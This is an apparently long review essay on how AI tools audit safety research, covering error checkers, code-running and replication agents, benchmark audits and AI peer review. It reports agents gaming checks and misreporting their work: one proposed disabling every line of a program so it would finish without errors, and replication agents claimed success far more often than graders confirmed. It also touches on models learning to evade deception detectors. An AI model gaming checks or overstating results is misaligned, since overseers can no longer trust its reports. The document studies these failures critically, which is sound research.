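In the invented jailbreak study from the first section, a filter blocked 97 of 100 prompts. Bianchi and colleagues' checker could detect a table that gave 96 instead, or a miscalculated confidence interval. It might also flag the claim that the filter protects all language models, because mismatches between claims and results count as objective errors. Its instructions would keep it from flagging the choice of test prompts or the lack of harmless requests, although design flaws like these are the main reasons to distrust the result.

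A safety paper could therefore pass with no flags and still provide almost no evidence that a defence works. Error counts could also make comparisons between fields misleading. More than half of the flags in the 2,500 papers concerned mathematics, so a set of alignment papers with few equations might receive fewer flags simply because there was less to check.

Bianchi and colleagues excluded criticisms of experimental design because they rarely have a clear right answer. Current models may well be able to offer useful criticisms of this kind. Torres describes a benchmark called TasteVal on which leading models now design experiments better than a group of 24 human experts. Google's tool already points out missing comparisons and confounding factors, or other influences that could explain a result. But an auditor cannot confirm these criticisms by redoing a calculation. Experts would have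 to judge whether each missing test mattered, and the readers of the security papers often disagreed over similar questions.

Other faults are not visible in the manuscript. Zhang and Abernethy excluded papers from their test if the authors had withdrawn them over a code bug or unreliable raw data, because a model that reads only the paper has little chance of finding either. The counting error in the invented deception study is another example. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds and reruns selected experiments, prioritizing those that support the most important claims.

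## Checking the code and methods of security papers

Someone has to look at the code to find the counting error in the invented deception study. Many leading security conferences invite authors to submit their code for artifact evaluation, in which volunteers check whether the code runs and, with the released data, reproduces the paper's results. Language models can now do some of this work. The evidence for this so far comes from security papers that use machine learning and from general machine-learning papers, and almost none comes from alignment research.

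### What artifact evaluation checks

Authors submit an artifact, which consists of their code, data and a Readme (a file of instructions). A committee then awards badges to artifacts that are available, that run, or that reproduce the published results. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* that each volunteer usually handles one to three artifacts, and that EuroSys, a computer systems conference, needed 98 volunteers in 2025. The badge rules also leave room for disagreement. When two members of Wu's team reviewed 24 software engineering artifacts, they initially agreed on the badge for only 54.2% of them. They disagreed, for example, about whether a "functional" artifact has to reproduce everything or only complete one representative run.

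Many security papers are published without code or other artifacts to evaluate. Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years examining 744 machine-learning papers that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 came with artifacts. The team got 46% of the artifacts to run, and 20% reproduced the published results.

A badge is weak evidence that a study was well designed. The invented jailbreak filter would earn every badge, because anyone who ran the code would see it block 97 of the same 100 prompts. The deception study would too, because its faulty script would print 4% every time.

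A person or model reading the script might notice that it skips long replies. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, presents AuditOwl, an agent that compares papers with their code. AuditOwl could retrieve code for 87 of 100 randomly sampled NeurIPS papers, and it reported 609 discrepancies in those 87. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies and judged 1.7% to be incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. That is very high precision, but it doesn't show how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed.

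### Predicting whether code will run

Heye, Kindermann and colleagues automated three parts of artifact evaluation for security papers (*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, 2026). RATE predicts from the paper and its README whether the code will run, PREPARE tries to run it, and ASSESS looks for flaws in the study's method.

RATE uses a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text, rather than asking the model for its opinion. A concept vector is a direction among these numbers that corresponds to an idea, in this case reproducibility. To find it, Heye and colleagues gave 12 papers to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The model processed each paper twice, with one prompt about papers that are easy to reproduce and another about papers that are difficult to reproduce. Only the prompt changed, so it caused the difference between the two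 hidden states. The team then reduced the 12 differences to one direction using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most.

The model then processes a new paper with a neutral prompt, and RATE measures how far the hidden state extends along that direction:

s = v · v̂ / ‖v̂‖

Here v is the paper's hidden state and v̂ is the concept vector. Each contains thousands of numbers, but in a simplified example with two, the concept vector might be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A paper at (2, 1) would score 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, and a paper at (0.5, 0.5) would score 0.7. A cutoff between those scores would give the two papers different verdicts.

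The published method takes the absolute value of each difference between hidden states, which discards the information about which prompt gave the larger number. This is a possible weakness because the resulting direction may not run from "difficult" to "easy".

### Running the code

PREPARE is an agent, a language model that can take actions and respond to their results. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and works in a container, a sealed environment where faulty code can do little damage. It enters commands to download and install the software, reads any error messages and tries again until the program runs or the agent has no more fixes to try.

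Heye and colleagues compared both stages with the results of Olszewski's manual study. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| | RATE | PREPARE | Both stages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers tested | 130 | 311 | 126 |
| Code ran for people | 56 | 82 | 33 |
| Tool's verdict was "runs" | 124 (53 correct) | 69 (23 correct) | 20 (9 correct) |
| Tool's verdict was "does not run" | 6 (3 correct) | 242 (183 correct) | 106 (82 correct) |
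| Tool's accuracy | 43.1% | 66.2% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy of always answering "does not run" | 56.9% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

The headline accuracy of 72% is therefore slightly lower than that of a program that rejects every paper. Heye and colleagues set RATE's cutoff to let nearly all runnable code through, and its recall is 95%. But it removes only six papers from the queue, three of which had runnable code.

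PREPARE's failures are also very weak evidence that a paper's code doesn't run. People had run the code successfully for 26% of all the papers, and for 24% of the papers where the agent failed. Some failures came from the test environment, which had no graphical desktop or specialised hardware. Others came from the agent, which in one case could not operate a text editor and did not try changing the file with a command instead.

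The agent's successes are also hard to interpret. Of the 69 artifacts it reported as running, 46 had not run for the human testers. The agent may have repaired some of these. But during development it also proposed disabling every line of a program, which would then finish without errors but compute nothing. Heye and colleagues changed the prompt to prevent this.

The reference labels also appear inconsistent. The combined test covers nearly as many papers as the RATE test, but it has 33 runnable papers instead of 56. The 33 probably include only papers whose code ran from the Readme's instructions alone. The paper's text also states that the combined tool wrongly rejected about 7% of papers, while its table implies 19%.

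Wu and colleagues dealt with the disabled-program problem by writing stricter rules. Their agent, ArtifactCopilot, records every repair it makes. Installing a missing package is acceptable, but changing the algorithm, the metric or the core data processing rules out a badge for working code. Precomputed results don't count toward that badge. On 60 software engineering artifacts, the agent chose the same badge as human reviewers 70.6% of the time. Three general-purpose coding agents also agreed with the reviewers more often under these rules than under the official badge policy, by 11 to 28 percentage points.

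### Ten pitfalls and thirty papers

ASSESS applies concept vectors to ten pitfalls that Arp and colleagues identified in machine-learning papers on security. One is the base-rate fallacy, in which researchers test a detector on data with a far higher share of attacks than occurs in actual use. This inflates the detector's precision, just as adding flawed papers to a validation sample inflates a model grader's precision.

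Heye and colleagues derived a separate vector for each pitfall from two prompts, one describing the pitfall as present and the other as absent. They then scored each paper for every pitfall. They used human labels to train a logistic regression classifier, a standard method for turning scores into probabilities, to recognize which scores indicate a pitfall.

Arp and colleagues had labelled only 30 papers. Heye and colleagues used ten to derive the vectors, which left 20 for testing.

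| Pitfall | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | Not tested, too few papers in one of the two groups |
| Data snooping (a form of leakage) | Not tested, for the same reason |
| Biased parameters | Close to random guessing |
| Seven others, including the base-rate fallacy, lab-only evaluation and an unsuitable threat model | Accuracy of 90% to 100%, F1 of 0.92 to 1 |

These results are much better than RATE's, but 18 correct answers out of 20 give a 95% interval from 70% to 97%. Heye and colleagues report only ranges for the seven pitfalls, and a suitable baseline depends on how common each pitfall is. Arp and colleagues found an unsuitable threat model in 60% of papers, so always answering "present" would give an F1 of about 0.75. For a pitfall in 25 of the 30 papers, the same answer would give 0.91, nearly as high as the lowest reported score. Heye and colleagues also don't specify which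 papers they used to fit the classifier. If those included test papers, the reported accuracy is too high.

Larger models can find some of these flaws by reading, including leakage, which ASSESS could not test. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave six models a paper on recognising human gestures from a drone. The gesture study recorded six people and apparently divided the individual video frames at random between training and testing, so the same people appeared in both sets. All six models identified the problem. However, Varga's prompt asked specifically about leakage, and the test included no paper without leakage, so it could not reveal false alarms.

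### Reproducing results with agents

A paper's code can run and still give different results from those in the paper. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested in *RECLAIM* whether agents could reproduce the main results of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. For each paper, they chose the published experiment that supported the central claim and needed the least compute, then set a number the agent had to match within a tolerance. For one paper on adapting image models, the target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a standard test set. Each of four agents tried each paper once. The table shows the results for the strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

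| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code, so the agent had to write it | 33 | 4 (12%) |

Another agent, Muse Spark 1.2, did slightly better without code, reproducing five papers (15%). Chance would not easily explain the fall from 41% to 12%, but it could explain the difference between 41% and 27%. Papers without code may also be harder to reproduce for other reasons.

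The agents' own reports were unreliable. They claimed success in 128 of 400 attempts, while the grader, Claude Sonnet 5, confirmed 73. The grader traced each number to the run that produced it. Three people also graded the attempts, and the grader's "reproduced" verdicts matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82.

Agents often failed because they didn't check their work. In 63 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never compared any part of it with the paper's numbers. In 46, it ran the wrong experiment. Unsuccessful attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so most agents stopped long before the limit. In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but its result fell outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions for comparison, so they could not tell whether the agent, random variation or the paper caused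 the mismatch.

RECLAIM did not include Claude, GPT or Gemini models as agents, and stronger models probably make fewer engineering mistakes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors firmly rejected the work. Among other faults, the agents tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as real findings. An agent with the same habit could easily report that a sound paper had failed to replicate.

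Success rates also depend on who sets the targets. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had a coding agent replicate four papers three times each, without the original code. The agent matched all 158 targets, but it had chosen them and decided what counted as a match. The papers also describe established methods that the agent had probably encountered in training.

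Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent called Faraday specifically for replication. Faraday is a model with 27 billion parameters that directs a much larger coding model. In each task, it receives a paper with one figure removed and has an hour and a fraction of one graphics processor to recreate the figure, usually at a smaller scale. A model judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from scientific papers that Faraday had not trained on.

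The judge is a weak substitute for an expert. Its rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with human rankings (1 is perfect agreement) on tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed. The experts' rankings also correlated weakly with one another (0.30).

Falck and colleagues also compared how Faraday and Claude worked. One figure in their test shows whether a game-playing agent can reuse skills it learned earlier. Faraday let the agent learn the skills first, while Claude gave it a ready-made library of them. Claude's version could produce a similar figure without testing whether the agent can reuse what it has learned.

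### How much does one failure show?

Faraday failed to replicate several results that Falck and colleagues were confident in, so they warn that a failed replication by Faraday does not show that the original research is wrong.

Suppose 80 of 100 papers have correct results, and an agent tries to reproduce all 100 with a 12% success rate. If it only ever reproduces correct results, its 88 failures include 68 correct papers and all 20 incorrect ones. Since 68 is 77% of 88, one failure should lower a reader's confidence in a result from 80% to 77%.

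In general, if p is the initial confidence and r is the agent's success rate, confidence after one failure is (p − r) / (1 − r). If the agent sometimes appears to reproduce incorrect results, a failure should lower confidence even less.

| Agent's success rate | Confidence after one failure, starting at 90% | Starting at 80% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (no code) | 89% | 77% | 43% |
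| 27% (retraining needed) | 86% | 73% | 32% |
| 41% (everything released) | 83% | 66% | 15% |

A failed replication is much stronger evidence against a paper when the replicator is more capable. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort by Raff, who reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. At that success rate, one failure would lower confidence in a paper from 80% to 44%.

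Repeated failures provide more evidence than a single failure only if they have different causes. Four independent failures by the 12% agent would reduce 80% confidence to 68%. But if the paper omits a setting that every attempt needs, all four will fail for the same reason, and confidence should stay near 77%.

If an agent can't install a package, its failed attempt provides no evidence about the paper's result. A faithful run that gives a different number is more informative. Such runs made up 19% of attempts in RECLAIM. As an invented example, if 80% of papers are correct, that figure is consistent with a rate of 15% for correct papers and 35% for incorrect ones. At those rates, one such run would lower the probability that a paper is correct from 80% to 63%.

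News coverage can easily miss these distinctions. SAI, an organisation co-founded by the University of Chicago researcher Chenhao Tan, had agents examine the 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026. They completed 105 reproductions, but reproduced more than 80% of a paper's claims in only eight. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* ("OpenAI researcher: none of us read papers any more"), a 2026 report from 虎嗅网, treats this as a sign of a credibility crisis. By the formula above, failing a test that 8 in 105 papers pass should lower confidence in a paper from 80% to about 78%. The report also lists missing files, broken dependencies and incomplete instructions, which are real faults in the released materials but don't show that the results are false.

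When an agent points to an error in a paper, people can check it without trusting the agent. *Falsification logbook* examines an ICML 2026 paper on how language models reason about relations. The paper reports a 45% drop in performance, but according to the logbook, the paper's own figures give a drop of about 35%. The agent ran no models, and a reader can verify the claim with a calculator.

### Attempts on alignment papers

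The logbook came from a public challenge to reproduce the papers accepted at ICML 2026. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. It classed 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later overturned some of the falsifications. Others held up, including one that identified a flaw in a theorem about robustness.

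There is no clear public example of an agent fully replicating a named alignment or security paper, though the 266 may include some. One documented attempt concerns *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which reports that a model trained against a deception detector may become honest, but may also learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, examined five of the paper's claims with Claude Haiku 4.5 but could not train the model, because Anthropic does not release its weights.

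The attempt consisted of five mathematics problems, and the model solved two. The logbook lists three claims as inconclusive, which is reasonable. But it lists a fourth, about how models evade detectors, as "directionally consistent" with the results, although the experiment involved no deception, detector or training. Counting this verdict as partial support in an audit would be wrong.

A proper replication would require training an open model against the detector and then examining its hidden states. This is similar to the work required by the retraining papers in RECLAIM, where the best agent succeeded 27% of the time. RECLAIM's success rates may not apply to the many safety papers that test closed commercial models, because RECLAIM excluded papers that depend on paid access to a model.

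## Auditing the benchmarks behind safety claims

A paper's result can replicate and still may not mean what the authors think. Many safety papers rely on a score from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If the tasks are broken or measure something other than safety, every paper that uses the benchmark has the same flaw, however carefully its authors ran the test.

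A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is said to measure. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, shows how a test can fall short. One question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, so better reasoning alone can raise the score.

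*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. The ranking by BBQ accuracy resembled the rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. Developers of commercial models often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so a new model could appear less biased just because it reasons better.

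*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had raised this problem for safety benchmarks in general. It compared dozens of models and found that many safety scores rose with general capability and with the computing power used in training. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanies the paper, reports that around half the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Developers could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

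*Safetywashing* proposes defining safety research as work on goals that are empirically separable from general capability. This definition would exclude some real safety gains, since a more capable model may be better at recognising a dangerous request. But a paper that credits a new training method with a higher safety score needs to show that the method did more than make the model more capable.

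### An agent that inspects test questions

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for faults in individual tasks. The paper applies it to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, drawn from developers' reports on leading models and from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025.

One agent downloads a benchmark's code and data, then writes a program that lists each task with its prompt, its reference answer and the location of the scoring code. A second agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, opens these files and looks for three kinds of fault: a prompt that is ambiguous or lacks necessary information, a software environment that conflicts with the prompt, and scoring that rejects good answers or accepts bad ones. It must cite a file as evidence for each fault and suggest a fix. This costs about $0.60 per task.

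The agent grades a fault by imagining that five experienced developers were given only the prompt. The fault is minor if a competent developer could work out what the test requires with some effort, for instance by searching the project's history. It is major if expertise couldn't make up for the missing information, or if the scoring checks for something the prompt doesn't require. A task that is clear but hard has no fault. In one task with a major fault, the prompt specifies an emulator that accepts keyboard input from other programs, but the test connects to the emulator at an exact file path that the prompt doesn't include.

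People checked 56 of the major faults. They fully agreed with 73% (95% interval 60% to 83%) and at least partly agreed with 91%. They also checked 30 minor faults, fully agreeing with 63% and at least partly agreeing with 83%.

To estimate recall, the team used 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had found independently. The system found 14 of them (67%) and partly identified another three. In this test it could read records of models attempting the tasks, whereas in the main audit it had only the task files. When the team audited several benchmarks both ways, the system working without records found an average of 53% of the major faults it had flagged with them.

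### Faults in safety and alignment tasks

Safety and alignment had the highest rate of major faults of the nine subject areas. The system found at least one major fault in 42.2% of the 3,900 safety tasks, which came from 22 benchmarks, compared with 25.7% of tasks across all areas and 13.2% in mathematics. Another 15.7% had only minor faults. About half the faults in this area concerned scoring, which often relies on a model judge.

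The rates for individual benchmarks vary enormously:

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks audited | Major fault | Minor fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE-Eval | Applying safety facts to new situations | 200 | 6 (3.0%) | 15 |
| OS-Harm | Harm by agents that operate a computer | 110 | 8 (7.3%) | 12 |
| DeceptionBench | Deception | 150 | 12 (8.0%) | 83 |
| BackdoorLLM | Hidden triggers for bad behaviour | 500 | 222 (44.4%) | 141 |
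| SeCodePLT | Security of generated code | 200 | 176 (88.0%) | 5 |
| BenchmarkCards | Documentation of other benchmarks | 200 | 197 (98.5%) | 0 |

In the median safety benchmark, about 27% of tasks had a major fault. A few benchmarks with very high rates account for much of the difference between this figure and the overall rate of 42.2% for safety benchmarks. One of them, BenchmarkCards, is a format for documenting benchmarks, so it probably shouldn't have been in the audit. Without it, the overall rate falls to about 39%.

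The hand-checked faults came from 12 benchmarks, none of them about safety, so the system's precision on safety tasks is unknown. It could well be lower, because the rubric suits tests of skill better than tests of safety. Under the rubric, a task is faulty if the prompt and ordinary expertise aren't enough to work out what the model must do to pass. But the prompt in a deception test can't reveal that honesty is rewarded, since a model might then be honest only for the test. This may explain some of the 83 minor faults in DeceptionBench, though the published counts don't include the reasons.

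The system also examines one task at a time. In the invented jailbreak study, it might find nothing wrong with any of the 100 prompts, because the study's flaw is that they all use the same trick. To find out what a whole benchmark measures, researchers can compare how different benchmarks rank the same models.

### Can one safety score replace another?

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety score in place of another. They used the official code to run four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models had AgentDojo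 results, so the main comparison covers the other three benchmarks and 18 models.

R-Judge's main measure is the F1 score. Because 52.7% of the benchmark's records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, avoids this problem because a program that always answers "unsafe" would score only 0.5.

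The three benchmarks also rank models differently. All scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. For R-Judge, the table gives specificity, the share of safe records that the model labels as safe.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

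Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but the worst R-Judge specificity. Part of the reason may be that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A model can then score well because it is too incompetent to finish the task, so greater capability can lower a safety score as well as raise it.

A benchmark's correlation with capability can also depend on which of its measures is used. Across 20 models, R-Judge's F1 score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while its specificity had a correlation of only 0.16.

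### Seven model coders and eighteen models

Wang, Han and colleagues classified the benchmarks by what they measure, then used seven language models from different developers to check whether the team's hypotheses had influenced the labels. Each model received a neutral description of each benchmark, without the hypotheses or results, and chose between "harm blocking" and "risk recognition", with the options in shuffled order. The models' answers matched the team's labels in 27 of 28 cases.

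This makes it less likely that the team chose labels to fit its findings. However, the team wrote the two definitions after seeing the results, and models trained on similar text may share misconceptions. The models' answers also depended on the options offered. In one round with two options, six of the seven models classed a test of blackmail and leaking as risk recognition. When the team added "task success" as a third option, six of the seven classed the same test as harm blocking.

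The small number of models limits the conclusions more than the labels do. In an early sample of seven models, those with higher R-Judge specificity tended to have lower AgentHarm scores (correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

After adjusting for capability, the team found no link between the safety scores and success on ordinary customer-service tasks. But with 18 models, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or stronger, so a moderate link could easily exist. The F1 result doesn't depend on sample size because it follows from the formula. The table of scores is also enough to show that the benchmarks aren't interchangeable for these models.

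After the same adjustment, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test across 19 models, though the interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour, but not of safety in general.

Desai and colleagues studied a larger sample of models and also found weak agreement among safety benchmarks. Model rankings on benchmarks of the same concept, such as bias or refusal, were often nearly uncorrelated. Benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice or a model judge, tended to rank models more similarly than benchmarks of the same concept did. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because a word such as "bias" can cover several different behaviours.

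### What experts found in 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger review, led by human experts, of benchmarks for language models in general. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189. Screening with GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522, from which a team of 29 experts chose 445 and coded them by hand.

Only 16.0% of the 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) gave evidence for their benchmark's construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks, which measure contested concepts such as "harmlessness".

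The model only excluded papers. On 50 papers that people had labelled, its F1 score was 84%. If its recall was also about 84%, it discarded roughly 85 papers that the experts would have included. This would distort the percentages only if the missing papers differed from the rest. The experts' coding adds more uncertainty, because when two of them coded the same 46 papers, their adjusted kappa averaged 0.52.

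Neither this review nor the comparisons of rankings examined the quality of the benchmarks' code. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) spent more than 220 hours running the code of safety benchmarks on jailbreaks, hallucination and prompt injection (the hidden instructions that InjecAgent tests). Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification, which matches 12 of the 31 in the study. Four of the 31 had no public code, so about 44% of those with code ran without modification.

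An update to OpenAI's software library broke benchmarks whose code did not specify which version it needed. Researchers who repair the same broken benchmark in different ways may get different scores from it. Benchmarks with ready-to-run code received more citations, as did those by more prominent authors, but citations had no clear relationship with standard measures of code quality.

### Five ways an audit can fail

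An audit also relies on software, which can contain the same kinds of fault. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe failures in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They edited the questions and measured how the scores of two small open models changed. Rewording a question should not change the score, but changing the property being tested often should.

| Failure | What happened in the audit |
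|---|---|
| An edit has no effect on the input | The scoring program ignored new answer labels, so the models saw the original questions |
| The software can't read the answers | It could interpret only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong |
| The scoring doesn't follow the benchmark's rules | A score of 0.99 on a stereotype test looked like fairness, but meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype |
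| The error bars ignore pairing | The program resampled original and edited questions separately, although each pair belongs together |
| The measure doesn't suit the benchmark | On BBQ, no change after swapping demographic groups could mean a fair model or a broken test |

The team introduced another scoring fault while fixing the first. The new program looked for two labels among the 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither label was there, so the program gave a default answer and reported that rewording had exactly zero effect. The team noticed the fault only when it inspected the underlying probabilities.

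Li and colleagues then proposed six checks for such audits and applied them to their ten combinations of model and benchmark. None passed all six, but this doesn't show whether the benchmarks are valid, because the team had not fully implemented two of the checks and so no combination could have passed. The list of failures comes from one case study and isn't meant to be complete, but is still useful for examining the other audits.

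A version of the first failure may have affected the automated benchmark auditor. Its first agent found only one task in the SafeVideo benchmark and four in Video-SafetyBench, which suggests that it may have mistaken files for tasks. If it gives the second agent the wrong files, that agent can report information as missing when the benchmark contains it.

Unreadable answers are a clear problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Li and colleagues require that software be able to interpret at least 95% of a model's answers, and only four of the 22 models meet that standard on InjecAgent. Llama-3.1-8B gave valid answers to 116 of 300 items. It scores 32% if the invalid answers are left out, 12% if they count as successful attacks and 74% if they count as safe. Wang, Han and colleagues publish all three figures for every model and report that their broad conclusions hold whichever way the invalid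 answers are treated.

They also avoid the third failure by using the benchmarks' official scorers. To estimate uncertainty, both they and Desai and colleagues resample whole groups of related models, because models from one developer are not independent. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues give no uncertainty interval for the 42.2% fault rate. Tasks in one benchmark often share a template or scoring program, so a single fault can recur hundreds of times. As a result, 3,900 tasks from 22 benchmarks provide much less evidence than 3,900 independent tasks would.

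In the fifth failure, which is the most serious for this group of audits, the automated auditor applies a standard meant for tests of skill to tests that may need to conceal their purpose. A correlation between safety and capability is also ambiguous, because the benchmark may be poor or models may really become safer as they improve. More precise measurement would not resolve either problem.

In Bean and colleagues' review, experts read the papers themselves, so most of these software failures don't apply. The exception is screening, where no human would have read an eligible paper that GPT-4o mini rejected.

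Li and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a log of every fault they find in their own work, including the wrong number each fault produced and how much the correction changed it. The most useful next check of the automated auditor would be on the safety tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues have released the findings for each task, so outside experts could check a random sample of the 2,964 major faults it reported in this area to see how many are real.

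## Model reviewers compared with human reviewers

Error checkers and code-running agents each do part of a peer reviewer's job, which also includes judging whether the evidence is sufficient and whether the work matters. Researchers have compared models with human reviewers on this broader task, using papers from machine learning, the natural sciences, medicine and the social sciences. None of these comparisons reports separate results for alignment papers.

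### How often people agree

In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees without telling either committee. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports both outcomes for 882 papers.

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
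| First committee rejects | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.35. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. The 580 joint rejections include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which slightly inflates the agreement. Without them, kappa is about 0.31.

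*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the same experiment, which the chairs of the 2014 conference ran on about 170 of 1,678 submissions. The committees disagreed on 25.9% of those papers, so the conference's growth since 2014 had not made decisions noticeably less consistent.

Human reviewers agreed even less on rare labels. The 2021 committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or "spotlights", with three in common. They flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethics review, again with three in common, which gives a kappa of about 0.11. A model grader tested against one committee's ethics flags would therefore score poorly even if its judgments were good.

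Disagreement among human reviewers limits how closely any grader can match their scores. The two committees' average final scores had a correlation of 0.586. If each average is a paper's underlying score plus independent random error, a grader that gave every paper its underlying score would have a correlation of only √0.586, or about 0.77, with one committee's averages. A model that agrees with human reviewers as well as they agree with one another is therefore below this limit. The model could also share the reviewers' biases, which this calculation doesn't measure.

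### A model review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI, another large AI conference, added one model-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate steps, and could run Python code and search the web. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, and OpenAI donated the credits.

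Each review carried a label identifying it as AI-generated, gave no score or recommendation, and came in addition to at least two human reviews. Authors and committee members could then rate individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They sent 5,834 replies, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, including these five:

| Criterion | Difference in mean rating |
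|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI better by 0.67 |
| Raising points nobody had considered | AI better by 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | AI better by 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | AI better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |
| Making technical errors | AI worse by 0.22 |
| Giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |

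These differences partly reflect who replied. Authors wrote 65% of the replies about human reviews, while ordinary reviewers wrote 65% of those about AI reviews. Authors also favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Authors may have resented human reviewers who gave their papers low scores, whereas the AI reviews contained no scores. Only 575 replies came from authors rating an AI review, so these replies cover at most 2.5% of the papers.

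Committee members considered the two kinds of review complementary. Of those who replied, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews' assessments of novelty and significance were poor.

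A test with planted errors showed a similar weakness. A language model inserted 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference, and another model judged whether the reviews caught them.

| Where the error was | Errors | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
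| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

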